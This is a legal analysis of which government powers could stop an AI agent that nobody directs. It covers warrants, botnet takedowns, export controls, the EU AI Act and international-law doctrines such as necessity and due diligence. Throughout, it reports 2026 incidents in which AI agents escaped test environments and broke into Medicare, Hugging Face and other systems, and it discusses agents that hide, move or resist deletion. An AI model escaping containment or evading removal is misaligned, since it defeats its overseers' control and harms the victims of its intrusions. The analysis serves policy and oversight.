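All four laws let a government act before the damage happens if it is imminent or likely. In practice, somebody has to foresee the damage, and nobody in the Australian government foresaw the Medicare intrusion. Security services exist partly to warn ministers, but in Canada and Australia they may have no mandate to watch an AI developer whose agents nobody is directing to do harm. A minister may therefore have the legal power to prevent a blackout but no agency that can lawfully find out about it in advance.

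Australia has partly closed this gap by placing duties on potential victims. Operators of many critical assets must keep a programme to identify hazards and reduce the risk from them, whatever their source. For the most important assets, called systems of national significance, the government can require exercises and vulnerability assessments. It can also require operators to install software that sends system information to the Australian Signals Directorate. This could reveal an intruding agent early, whoever sent it. But the information comes from power companies and hospitals, so it would not show that a laboratory's agents had begun to break out of their tests.

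The time limits suit a flood better than an agent that can hide. Suppose an agent with no operator shuts down a network in January, disappears and returns in June. An Australian authorisation would have expired after 20 days and British regulations after 30, unless ministers had kept renewing them while nothing happened. The Canadian Act also requires a national emergency to be "of a temporary nature". Each shutdown would qualify as temporary, but an agent that nobody could ever fully remove would be permanent, so Parliament would need to deal with it by ordinary legislation.

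Most of the powers also apply to the damaged system rather than to the computers running the agent. ASD can delete programs and disconnect machines only on the asset named in the minister's authorisation, and it cannot take offensive cyber action against whoever is responsible. American companies' defensive measures may not destroy or substantially harm another organisation's systems without its consent.

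Under a useful exception in the Australian Act, the minister's orders can also cover other assets in critical sectors, including commercial data storage and processing. If the agent were running in a Sydney data centre and the conditions were met, the minister could order the owner to disconnect it. Police who may want to prosecute someone later should still obtain the records under their own powers, because information that a company hands over under one of these emergency directions is generally inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

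Supporters of event-based laws can fairly argue that the limits are a strength. Ministers have to justify using the powers to Parliament or in a public notice, the powers expire, and no agency gets a reason to keep files on AI researchers. A judge can also establish how many homes lost power far more easily than what an unknown operator intended.

But a power that requires no culprit can be used against people who did nothing wrong. British regulations could allow the government to seize a data centre, with or without compensation, because a customer's agent was running there. Canada's Act provides for reasonable compensation to people the government orders to provide services. A legislature that wants to use event-based powers against AI agents should settle the question of compensation in advance, since the owners of the computers will often be victims too.

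Officials can use both kinds of law at the same time. After an unexplained blackout, the minister can use the infrastructure powers to restore electricity while ASIO investigates whether a foreign state was behind it. The minister's authorisation remains valid even if ASIO finds no foreign state, because it doesn't require one to be involved.

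## Choosing a power to investigate, disrupt or stop the agent

Suppose a stray AI agent blacks out part of Britain and MI5 decides that the blackout threatens national security. MI5 then has a mandate, but the mandate alone doesn't allow its officers to log in to the server running the agent and delete it. An officer who did so without a warrant would probably commit the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, because the officer, unlike the agent's developers, would plainly intend the access.

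The right power depends on whether the agency wants to act on a person, a machine or a company. Arrest, surveillance of a suspect and most sanctions target a person, so they achieve little if nobody directed the harm. A computer warrant targets a machine, and an order to a developer or hosting company targets a business that can switch the machine off.

Sometimes the agency needs no legal power because whoever controls the machine agrees to help. A hospital can let the police delete an agent from its network, and a hosting company can usually suspend a customer whose software is attacking others. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) points out that a company hosting an agent may have direct technical control that governments lack. Legal powers matter most when the host refuses or nobody can find out whose machine it is.

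### Warrants for entering a computer

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is well suited to an agent with no known operator. A targeted equipment interference warrant, which authorises officials to hack into a device, can cover the equipment of a particular person or organisation, "equipment in a particular location", or equipment that may be in use for a particular activity. Officials who know only that the agent is running in a certain data centre could therefore describe the place or the attacks without naming an operator.

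MI5 must show that the warrant is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic interests that are also relevant to national security. In an urgent case, the Judicial Commissioner can review the warrant up to three working days after the Secretary of State issues it.

The warrant's main limit is that it only covers obtaining information. MI5 could use it to copy the agent's prompts and logs, but would need another power to delete the agent. The most likely one is section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets a Secretary of State authorise specified action against specified property. That section doesn't require a culprit either, although the action must help the agency carry out one of its statutory functions. It also doesn't require a Judicial Commissioner's approval in advance, so deleting an agent can need less scrutiny than copying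 its logs.

In Australia, ASIO can get a computer access warrant from the Attorney-General for a particular computer, for the computers on particular premises, or for those of a person "whose identity may or may not be known". This wording also suits an agent whose source is unknown. But the warrant must help ASIO collect intelligence on a matter important to "security", as ASIO's statute defines it. If that definition doesn't cover undirected agents, the flexible wording about computers doesn't help.

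### Cyber operations in Canada and Australia

The *Communications Security Establishment Act* of 2019 allows Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), to carry out two kinds of cyber operation. A defensive operation must help protect the computer systems of federal institutions, or other systems the minister has designated as important to the government. The clause doesn't mention an attacker. An active operation can disrupt or degrade capabilities and activities, but only those of "a foreign individual, state, organization or terrorist group", and only as they relate to international affairs, defence or security.

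If the agent in Singapore were attacking Canada's tax system, CSE could therefore shut it down defensively without knowing who ran it, or whether anyone did. CSE would have a weaker case if the agent had stopped attacking but was likely to start again somewhere else, or if the victim was a hospital that the minister had not designated. The alternative, an active operation, would need a foreign target. A lawyer could name the hosting company, which is a foreign organisation even if it is innocent. That reading fits the law's wording, but the Canadian government would be treating a business as an adversary because of one of its customers.

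CSE may not direct either kind of operation at Canadians, at anyone in Canada or at any part of the global information infrastructure in Canada. If the same agent were running in Montreal, CSE could only assist the police or CSIS, under their powers and limits. CSIS would still have to stay within its own definition of a threat, and it would need a judge's warrant for any measure that would otherwise be unlawful.

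The defence minister authorises CSE's operations, but must consult the foreign minister on defensive ones and have the foreign minister's request or consent for active ones. The defence minister must also conclude that CSE could not reasonably achieve the objective by other means, such as a phone call to the host.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has a narrower remit abroad. Under Australia's *Intelligence Services Act 2001*, it gathers intelligence about "people or organisations outside Australia" and may disrupt cybercrime they undertake. ASD could therefore collect intelligence about the Singapore host. Disrupting the agent is harder to justify because there must be a serious crime and a person or organisation that committed it, and an undirected break-in may involve neither. ASD's power to intervene on critical infrastructure does not have these requirements, but it applies to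 the damaged system in Australia.

| Power | What it can be aimed at | Must someone be behind the agent? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK equipment interference warrant | Equipment of a person, in a place or used for an activity | No | Only for obtaining information |
| UK property warrant | Specified property | No | Must serve one of the agency's functions |
| ASIO computer access warrant | A computer, premises or a person's computers | No | The matter must fall within "security" |
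| Canadian defensive operation | Systems outside Canada | No | Must help protect federal or designated systems |
| Canadian active operation | Foreign individuals, states, organisations or terrorist groups | Yes, although a foreign host might qualify | Must relate to international affairs, defence or security |
| ASD disruption | Cybercrime from outside Australia | Yes | Requires a serious crime |

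Any of these agencies might want to use its own AI agent to hunt the stray one, since a human team could be too slow. Baldoni expects defensive agents to block connections and isolate systems almost instantly, and thinks governments should authorise limited categories of action in advance. Legislators may find it hard to oversee these actions. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared six national oversight bodies in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* and found that at most one could lawfully be told within 72 hours that the state had authorised an offensive autonomous cyber weapon. Their proposal excludes purely defensive tools, but an agent that enters someone else's server to delete a program is hard to classify as defensive or offensive.

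### Botnet removals in the United States

A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. American investigators have repeatedly disabled botnet software on private computers with court approval, sometimes before they could name anyone responsible. These cases are the best precedent for acting on machines when there is nobody to charge.

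The first was Coreflood, a program that stole passwords and banking details and had infected more than two million computers. In April 2011 the Justice Department sued 13 unidentified defendants in a federal court in Connecticut, relying on statutes that allow injunctions against fraud and illegal interception. Investigators also used search warrants to seize five servers that controlled the botnet. The court let the government run a substitute server, which sent a command to stop Coreflood running whenever an infected computer in the United States requested instructions.

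The command didn't remove Coreflood, which started again each time the computer restarted, so the substitute server had to keep resending the command. The government promised not to look at anything stored on the computers, and owners who wanted to keep the malware could opt out. In about ten days, the daily number of check-ins from American computers fell from nearly 800,000 to fewer than 100,000. The FBI later deleted the program from about 19,000 machines, but only with their owners' written consent.

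At that time, a federal magistrate judge could generally approve searches only within the judge's own district, which was impractical for a botnet spread across the country. Since December 2016, an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed one judge to approve remote searches in many districts if technical means have concealed the computers' location. The judge can also approve them in investigations of certain computer damage offences if the damaged computers are in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, which can include email.

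| Operation | Legal basis | Machines infected | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Civil injunction and search warrants | Over 2 million | Stop the program; delete it only with consent |
| Kelihos, 2017 | Injunction and Rule 41 warrant | Tens of thousands | Redirect the botnet's traffic and record addresses, but not read content |
| Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021 | Rule 41 warrant | Hundreds of the servers cleaned were in the US | Copy and delete the intruders' access scripts, but not fix the underlying flaw |
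| Qakbot, 2023 | Rule 41 warrants | About 700,000, over 200,000 of them in the US | Send an uninstaller for Qakbot and leave other malware alone |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Nine Rule 41 warrants | About 4,200 cleaned in the US | Trigger the program's own self-delete command |

The operations became more intrusive over time. In 2011 the FBI asked before deleting anything. Ten years later it deleted files from the Exchange servers and told many of the owners afterwards. Each court order still covered only one identified program and a short list of actions. In the Exchange case the FBI could have protected the owners better by also fixing the flaw, but it didn't have permission.

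The main legal difficulty in using these warrants for an AI agent is that they require a suspected crime, though not a suspect. The ground for damage in five districts refers to offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which require that somebody at least intentionally accessed a computer or knowingly transmitted something. The ground for concealed locations doesn't name an offence, but it still requires a suspected crime.

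This gap is narrower than it looks. On the first day of an unexplained attack, investigators usually have good reason to suspect a crime, because most break-ins are crimes. If they learn that a company set the agent a lawful task, the suspicion may disappear, but they have found an operator who can switch the agent off. The lack of a warrant therefore matters only if the evidence rules out a crime and the operator no longer controls the agent. Even then, victims can consent to having the agent removed from their own machines.

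An agent may be technically harder to remove than Coreflood or PlugX. Coreflood responded to any server that sent the right command, and PlugX contained a way to delete itself. An agent may have no such command, and it might detect the removal and move elsewhere. It may also be a small program on an infected machine that sends requests to a model on a developer's servers. Deleting the program would stop that copy. Cancelling the account it uses to reach the model could stop many copies at once, but requires the developer's help.

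### Orders to a hosting company

A Secretary of State could use a national security notice to deal with an uncooperative host. Section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act lets the minister give one to a telecommunications operator in the UK, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval. The notice can require "any conduct" for certain purposes, including dealing with an emergency as defined in the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. The definition of an operator is broad enough to cover many cloud companies. If an agent in a British data centre were causing blackouts, a minister could arguably order the company to suspend the account without identifying the account's owner. A notice cannot replace a required warrant, so MI5 would still need one to read the agent's files.

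A White House memorandum of August 2026 lets vetted companies carry out specified cyber-surveillance if the government approves each operation in writing. Baldoni treats it as a model for AI incidents because the companies supply the technical means while the government keeps the authority. The surveillance must target foreign criminal organisations, so the memorandum would not cover a stray research agent. Baldoni also proposes new rules that would set agreed limits within which hosts could isolate or suspend an agent. A host can already do most of this on its own machines under its contracts.

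### American export controls on a model

Export controls have given the United States a quick way to cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the practical effect "a global kill switch".

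Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The head of its export control bureau later told Congress that the decision required no review by other agencies, S&P Global reports. The government was concerned about people misusing the models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to Reuters.

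The letter's legality is doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that concerns exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The second is a strange basis for a rule covering all foreigners worldwide. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology.

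Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a model as the release of its technology, because the user sees the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department's best reply is that a rival could copy the model through distillation, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But export rules already exempt some software that an expert could reverse engineer with great effort, so the possibility of copying is a weak argument. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not go that far.

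No court has settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that a legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned. Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos licence in a letter of 26 June, which also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The power may therefore work well in practice even if it would not survive a legal challenge.

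An export licence requirement would be much less useful against a stray agent. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so a licence requirement would have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the models behind the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, but their American colleagues could have continued the same work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the July failure to deployment and containment. Neither export controls nor the release reviews in Executive Order 14409 address these.

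Export law could matter more if an agent copied a model's weights to a server abroad. American civil penalties for unlicensed exports don't generally require intent, so the developer might be liable for a transfer that nobody intended. But the weights would have to be subject to an export control. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before the main obligations took effect. Commerce would probably have to send another letter to control the weights, and a letter sent after the transfer would not recover them.

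A more recent rule, which took effect on 19 November, concerns the computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control arm, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop customers evading chip controls by renting machines in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also adds a licence requirement for sending such chips to Singapore and some other places.

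That gives Washington some influence over a Singapore host that wants American chips. But the test depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and an agent with no operator has none. The agent would also probably rent too little computing power to count as significant.

### The European Commission's powers over developers

Officials in the four countries, none of which belongs to the European Union, may still benefit from its powers because the largest American developers sell their models there. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.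 A further regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, has governed the procedure for evaluations and fines since 10 August.

The Commission doesn't have to find a spy, a crime or a hostile state to use these powers, because they are not national security powers. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Act's preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among them. That phrase describes the incidents of 2026 better than any threat definition in intelligence law.

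The Commission's AI Office first used its new powers against OpenAI and Anthropic, over the intrusions at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that an Anthropic model had entered. It sent both companies formal requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests to leading developers covered security, including whether their models run in environments that the models can't break out of. On 9 October the Commission also convened its panel of scientific advisers to discuss loss of control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

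Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it excludes research, testing and development on a model "prior to" its being placed on the market or put into service. The argument for the companies is that both incidents happened during tests, which the words "research, testing or development" describe exactly. If the exclusion covers those tests, the Commission has no more authority over how a laboratory contains its models than over any other internal experiment.

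There are three answers to this. First, the exclusion depends on timing, so it shouldn't protect tests on a model that customers can already use. Second, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains, it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real companies. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because the developers had planned tests in closed environments and the agents reached those companies only by accident. Third, the Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", although a preamble can only help to interpret an article, not override it.

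The Commission's best argument may be that a developer's duty to assess risks would mean little if it began only at release, since testing is when a developer learns what a model can do. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the models later went on sale in Europe, the Commission could investigate whether the assessment for that release took proper account of the break-outs, without claiming authority over the test itself. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned that in many cases the Act doesn't account for how AI researchers work.

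Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The scope of the exclusion therefore remains unsettled.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, its powers are too slow to stop an agent that is causing damage now. It would have to ask questions, evaluate the model and hear the developer before imposing a fine. Withdrawing a model from sale would not stop a copy running inside the laboratory. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that EU rules were built for "human operators and static software" and lack a way to deal with autonomous systems while they operate. Staffing is another constraint. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports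 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. The Commission is much better placed to make a developer improve its containment after an incident.

### From target to power to approval

An official who needs to stop an agent can work through the choice in this order:

1. Find the machine that is causing the harm, and establish whether the victim, a host, the developer or nobody known controls it. The next section deals with machines in another country.
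2. Ask whoever controls the machine to preserve the agent's records and then suspend it.
3. If that fails, choose a power that fits the target. Describe a computer by its location or activity, give an order to a company that can carry it out, and use a power against a person only if there is evidence of one.
4. Check that the power allows the intended action, since reading an agent's files and deleting the agent may need separate authority. Check too that its underlying condition is met, whether that is a threat within the mandate, a suspected crime or an emergency.
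5. Get the approval that the power requires, and tell the judge or minister what is still unknown. The request should identify the software, list the permitted actions and say how officials will notify innocent owners.

The most likely mistake is to apply for a warrant against a suspect who doesn't exist. An officer might mistake one of the fake identities from AISI's tests for a real hacker and seek a warrant for equipment "used by" that person. No such person uses any equipment, so the warrant might authorise nothing. A "John Doe" application, as in the Coreflood case, is reasonable as long as a real person probably exists but hasn't been identified. The officer should still tell the judge that the intruder may be an agent that nobody directed.

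Officials can also send an order to the wrong company. If the agent's model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off access. If the agent has its own copy of an open model on a rented machine, the developer may be unable to stop it, and the order should go to the company hosting the machine.

Deleting the agent too early is harder to correct, because its prompts and logs may be lost. In the Exchange operation, the FBI copied the intruders' scripts before removing them. If danger to patients forces an official to delete first, the official should at least have the host save an image of the machine.

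## When the harm crosses a border

A British warrant or a Canadian ministerial authorisation can make a cyber operation lawful at home, but it gives officials no rights in another country, such as Singapore. If an AI agent that no one directs is running on a server there, the simplest legal basis for removing it is Singapore's consent. Singapore's police can switch the machine off, or its government can let foreign officials do so. If Singapore refuses or cannot act in time, the victim's lawyers must ask whether any state is responsible for the agent and whether their own state may act without consent.

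### When an agent's conduct counts as a state's own

Lawyers usually start with the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a UN body that codifies international law. The UN General Assembly merely took note of the International Law Commission's text in December 2001, so it is not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of it as binding custom. A state is responsible only if the conduct counts as its own and also breaches one of its international obligations. Four of the articles are most relevant to the first condition:

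- Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as a ministry, an army or a government laboratory.
- Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority, when they are exercising it.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

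OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal fits none of these. The company is not part of the American government, and researching medical spending is not an exercise of governmental authority. Nothing suggests that the government instructed the company to intrude or has since adopted the intrusion as its own. A government does not adopt a company's conduct merely by declining to criticise it. In 1980 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Iran responsible for the students' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, but only from the time Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to prolong it.

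The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows, as Csernatoni and Pawlak point out, that a government can abruptly change who has access to AI systems. But a power to stop a company is different from control over what the company does, so this power does not show that Washington controls its AI companies closely enough for Article 8. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but still required proof of "effective control" over the particular operations in which they broke the law. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák reads instructions, direction and control as three separate tests, so a government that gave instructions could be responsible without controlling every step. In the Medicare case, Washington neither gave instructions nor exercised control.

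The answer could change if a company was working for the government. Suppose a company is carrying out approved cyber-surveillance under the White House memorandum of August 2026 and one of its agents strays into an Australian system. If the company was exercising governmental authority under Article 5, the United States would be responsible even if the agent exceeded its instructions, because Article 7 makes a state responsible for official bodies that exceed their authority or instructions. If the company was only following instructions under Article 8, the test in the Commission's commentary is whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A government does not generally take on the risk that a contractor will carry out a lawful task unlawfully.

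The AISI incident is easier to attribute, because tests run by a government body are Britain's own conduct under Article 4, even if an agent goes beyond its task. The same would be true of a defensive agent. If Canada's signals intelligence agency sent an AI agent to delete a stray one in Singapore, and the agency's agent also wiped a hospital's files, Canada could not avoid responsibility by showing that no officer had ordered it to wipe them.

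The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent or negligence. Whether a state must have been at fault depends on the obligation it is accused of breaking. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* is therefore only partly right when it claims that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence "depend on identifiable human intent". Intent does matter in parts of the law, since instructions normally come from someone who wants something done. internationallaw.blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that international law is relying more on effects, causation and foreseeability. On that approach, Britain would struggle to call the AISI agent's conduct unforeseeable, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on.

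After attributing a harm to a state, the victim must still show what obligation that state broke. In 2018 Britain's Attorney General said there was no rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. The United States has said that an operation on a computer in another country is not automatically unlawful. Canada accepts that sovereignty is a binding rule but excludes operations with negligible effects. The Medicare agent did hardly any damage and coerced nobody, so Australia would have had trouble proving a breach even if an American government laboratory had run the agent.

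### Due diligence and the state that hosts the agent

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop somebody else. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. It is well suited to cases involving an AI agent of unknown origin, because Britain won even though nobody proved who had laid the mines.

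The party that causes the harm doesn't have to be hostile, either. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and trees in Washington state. The company's business was lawful, but the tribunal held Canada responsible for the harm. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the fumes had caused physical damage for years.

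The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats due diligence as binding. Under its Rule 6, a state must not let its territory be used for operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences. A state that knows or should know of such an operation must take feasible steps to end it. Most of the experts rejected a general duty to monitor networks in order to prevent such operations. For private actors, the experts asked whether the operation would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out, so the dispute about sovereignty arises here too.

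Governments disagree about whether this duty is legally binding in cyberspace. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have published positions accepting that it is. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a binding duty, and the United States has not accepted one either. Sceptics point out that in 2015 a UN group of government experts listed a similar commitment among voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, which would be odd if it were already compulsory. Supporters answer that the duty in *Corfu Channel* was general, and that a state which wants an exception for computers should have to show its legal basis. The supporters have the better argument on principle, but two of the four countries considered here do not accept their conclusion.

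Australia's published position is more cautious than Germany's. Under it, a state "should take reasonable steps" if it knows of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and can end it. A private company's accident may not be an "internationally wrongful act", because that term normally describes what states do. On a strict reading, Australia's own wording would not cover the Medicare intrusion.

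If an agent on a server in Singapore is attacking Australian hospitals, Australia's first practical step is to give the Singaporean government the server's address and evidence of the harm. Singapore can then no longer say it did not know. This notice matters more with AI because, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*, AI is expected to make cyber operations harder for victim states to detect. A host state, where nothing is going wrong, is even less likely to notice them. Singapore would not have to guarantee that the attacks stop. If its police disconnect the server promptly, it has met its duty even if the agent moves to Malaysia.

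### Necessity, condition by condition

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground outside British territorial waters and spilled oil towards the coast of Cornwall. After salvage attempts failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Its only legal justification was the extreme danger, and no state protested. The Commission cites the case in its commentary to illustrate necessity, a plea that excuses a state for breaking an obligation in order to protect itself from a grave danger. The danger can come from an accident or an unknown source, so this plea best fits an agent that nobody directed.

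Article 25 sets strict conditions. Suppose the agent in Singapore is shutting down hospital networks across Australia, nobody knows who runs it, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants to delete it remotely.

**An essential interest.** Keeping hospitals running would certainly qualify, as would protecting the electricity or water supply. A statistics portal would not.

**The peril must be grave and imminent.** An attack in progress meets this condition if patients are at risk. The condition is harder to meet if the agent has become inactive. Hungary cited the danger to the environment when it stopped work on a Danube dam in 1989. In 1997, the ICJ accepted that the environment was an essential interest but found the danger too uncertain. It added that a distant peril can still be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Officials would therefore need evidence that the agent was going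 to attack again, such as instructions in its files, rather than a general fear of AI.

**The act must be the only way to remove the danger.** The plea fails if there is another lawful way, even a costlier or less convenient one. Australia would have to ask the hosting company and the Singaporean government first, unless patients would die while it waited for an answer. It would also have to consider whether the hospitals could safely disconnect their own systems. Most requests to delete an agent abroad would fail this condition, because hosts usually cooperate.

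**The action must not seriously harm others' essential interests.** Deleting one program on a rented server is unlikely to harm Singapore much. Shutting down a whole data centre could, if Singapore's hospitals used it. The agency therefore has to know what else is running on the machine, which may be difficult to find out quickly if the agent copies itself.

A state cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the situation. The commentary requires a substantial contribution, so a slow security update at one hospital would probably not count. If the agent had escaped from an Australian government laboratory, Australia would very likely lose the plea. A state that acts without knowing the agent's origin therefore risks losing the plea if the agent turns out to be its own.

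The plea of necessity must also be available for the obligation that was breached. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, but deleting software without physical effects falls far short of aggression. Even if the plea succeeds, Australia may still have to compensate the hosting company for its losses.

The *Tallinn Manual* applies necessity to cyber operations whose source is private or unclear, and Germany and the Netherlands have both said that a state may rely on it in narrow circumstances. The objection is that necessity rewards a state for knowing little, because a government that cannot prove who attacked it need only describe the danger, and that powerful governments will do so more often. The ICJ has tried to limit this by insisting that the state invoking necessity is not the only judge of whether the conditions are met.

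A British lawyer might argue that no separate rule protects sovereignty in cyberspace. If that is right, a state that quietly deletes an agent from a server in Singapore may breach no obligation, and so may not need the plea. Singapore could still treat the operation as foreign officials enforcing their law on its territory.

### Why countermeasures and self-defence fit badly

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, but is lawful as a response to that state's own wrongful act. It aims to make that state comply with its obligations. Under Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's text, countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end when the other state complies. Before taking them, the injured state should normally ask for compliance and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its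 rights.

When nobody is directing an agent, the injured state has nobody to pressure. Countermeasures against the United States would not have changed what OpenAI's agent did in June, because the US government was not directing it. If the source is unknown, a government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state commits a wrongful act itself, even if it acted in good faith. Countermeasures become possible if the host state knows about the agent and refuses to stop it, since that refusal may be a breach. But this argument depends on due diligence being a legal obligation, so Britain could hardly use it without changing its published position.

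Self-defence requires an "armed attack" under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which lawyers generally take to mean an operation whose scale and effects resemble those of a serious use of force. An agent that read Medicare files would fall far short of this, but one that caused many deaths by shutting down hospitals might qualify. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that only scale and effects counted, not the attacker's intention. The ICJ has been less clear. In a 2003 case about mines and missiles in the Persian Gulf, it rejected the American claim of self-defence partly because there was no proof that a mine was meant for American ships.

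Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state can claim self-defence against attacks by groups that no state controls. In 2004 the ICJ described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by one state against another. Supporters of a broader right argue that Article 51 does not specify who the attacker must be. They cite the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces entered American territory and destroyed a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada, and the Security Council's recognition of self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States, Canada and Australia later justified military action against Islamic State in Syria partly by arguing that Syria was unwilling or unable to stop the group's attacks.

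If that view is right, a government could try to extend it from terrorists to an agent that nobody directs. The text of Article 51 would not rule this out, but all the precedents involve organised people who chose to fight. Self-defence must also be necessary, and officials who can remove the agent by deleting a program have no reason to use force. In that case, they are better off pleading necessity or consent. Unlike those pleas, self-defence means calling the accident an armed attack, and allies may then offer military help against a state that had no part in it.

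### What Australia asked for after the Medicare intrusion

None of these doctrines would have justified an Australian operation against computers in the United States. The intrusion was long over when the Australian government heard of it, and its impact was too small to count as a grave and imminent peril. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to White in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*.

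Australia also had a weak claim against Washington for failing to prevent the intrusion. The harm was slight, and there is no sign that American officials knew of the intrusion while it was happening. The Commerce Department had forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models only six days earlier, so the government clearly had some means of stopping a dangerous system, but it had to know of the danger to use them. A second intrusion by the same company's agents would give Australia a better case, because Washington has now had a public warning.

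Compensation from the American government was also unavailable. States have agreed on a stricter rule for space objects. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, without proof of fault. The rule also covers private launches. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. No comparable treaty covers AI agents.

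Australia could still have asked the United States for whatever American agencies knew about the incident, and for an assurance that they would promptly pass on similar reports from AI companies. If the Australian Federal Police had opened a criminal investigation, they could have sought OpenAI's records through the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. Australia could also have responded with retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as formally protesting or excluding OpenAI from government contracts. Retorsion does not require a finding that the United States was responsible.

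In practice, Australia took its complaint to OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in New York on 24 September that he had spoken to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that day to express "extreme concern" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Albanese also complained about how OpenAI had reported the intrusion, and referred the incident to a parliamentary committee. He did not mention a demand to Washington in his opening statement. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that by 29 September OpenAI had promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks.

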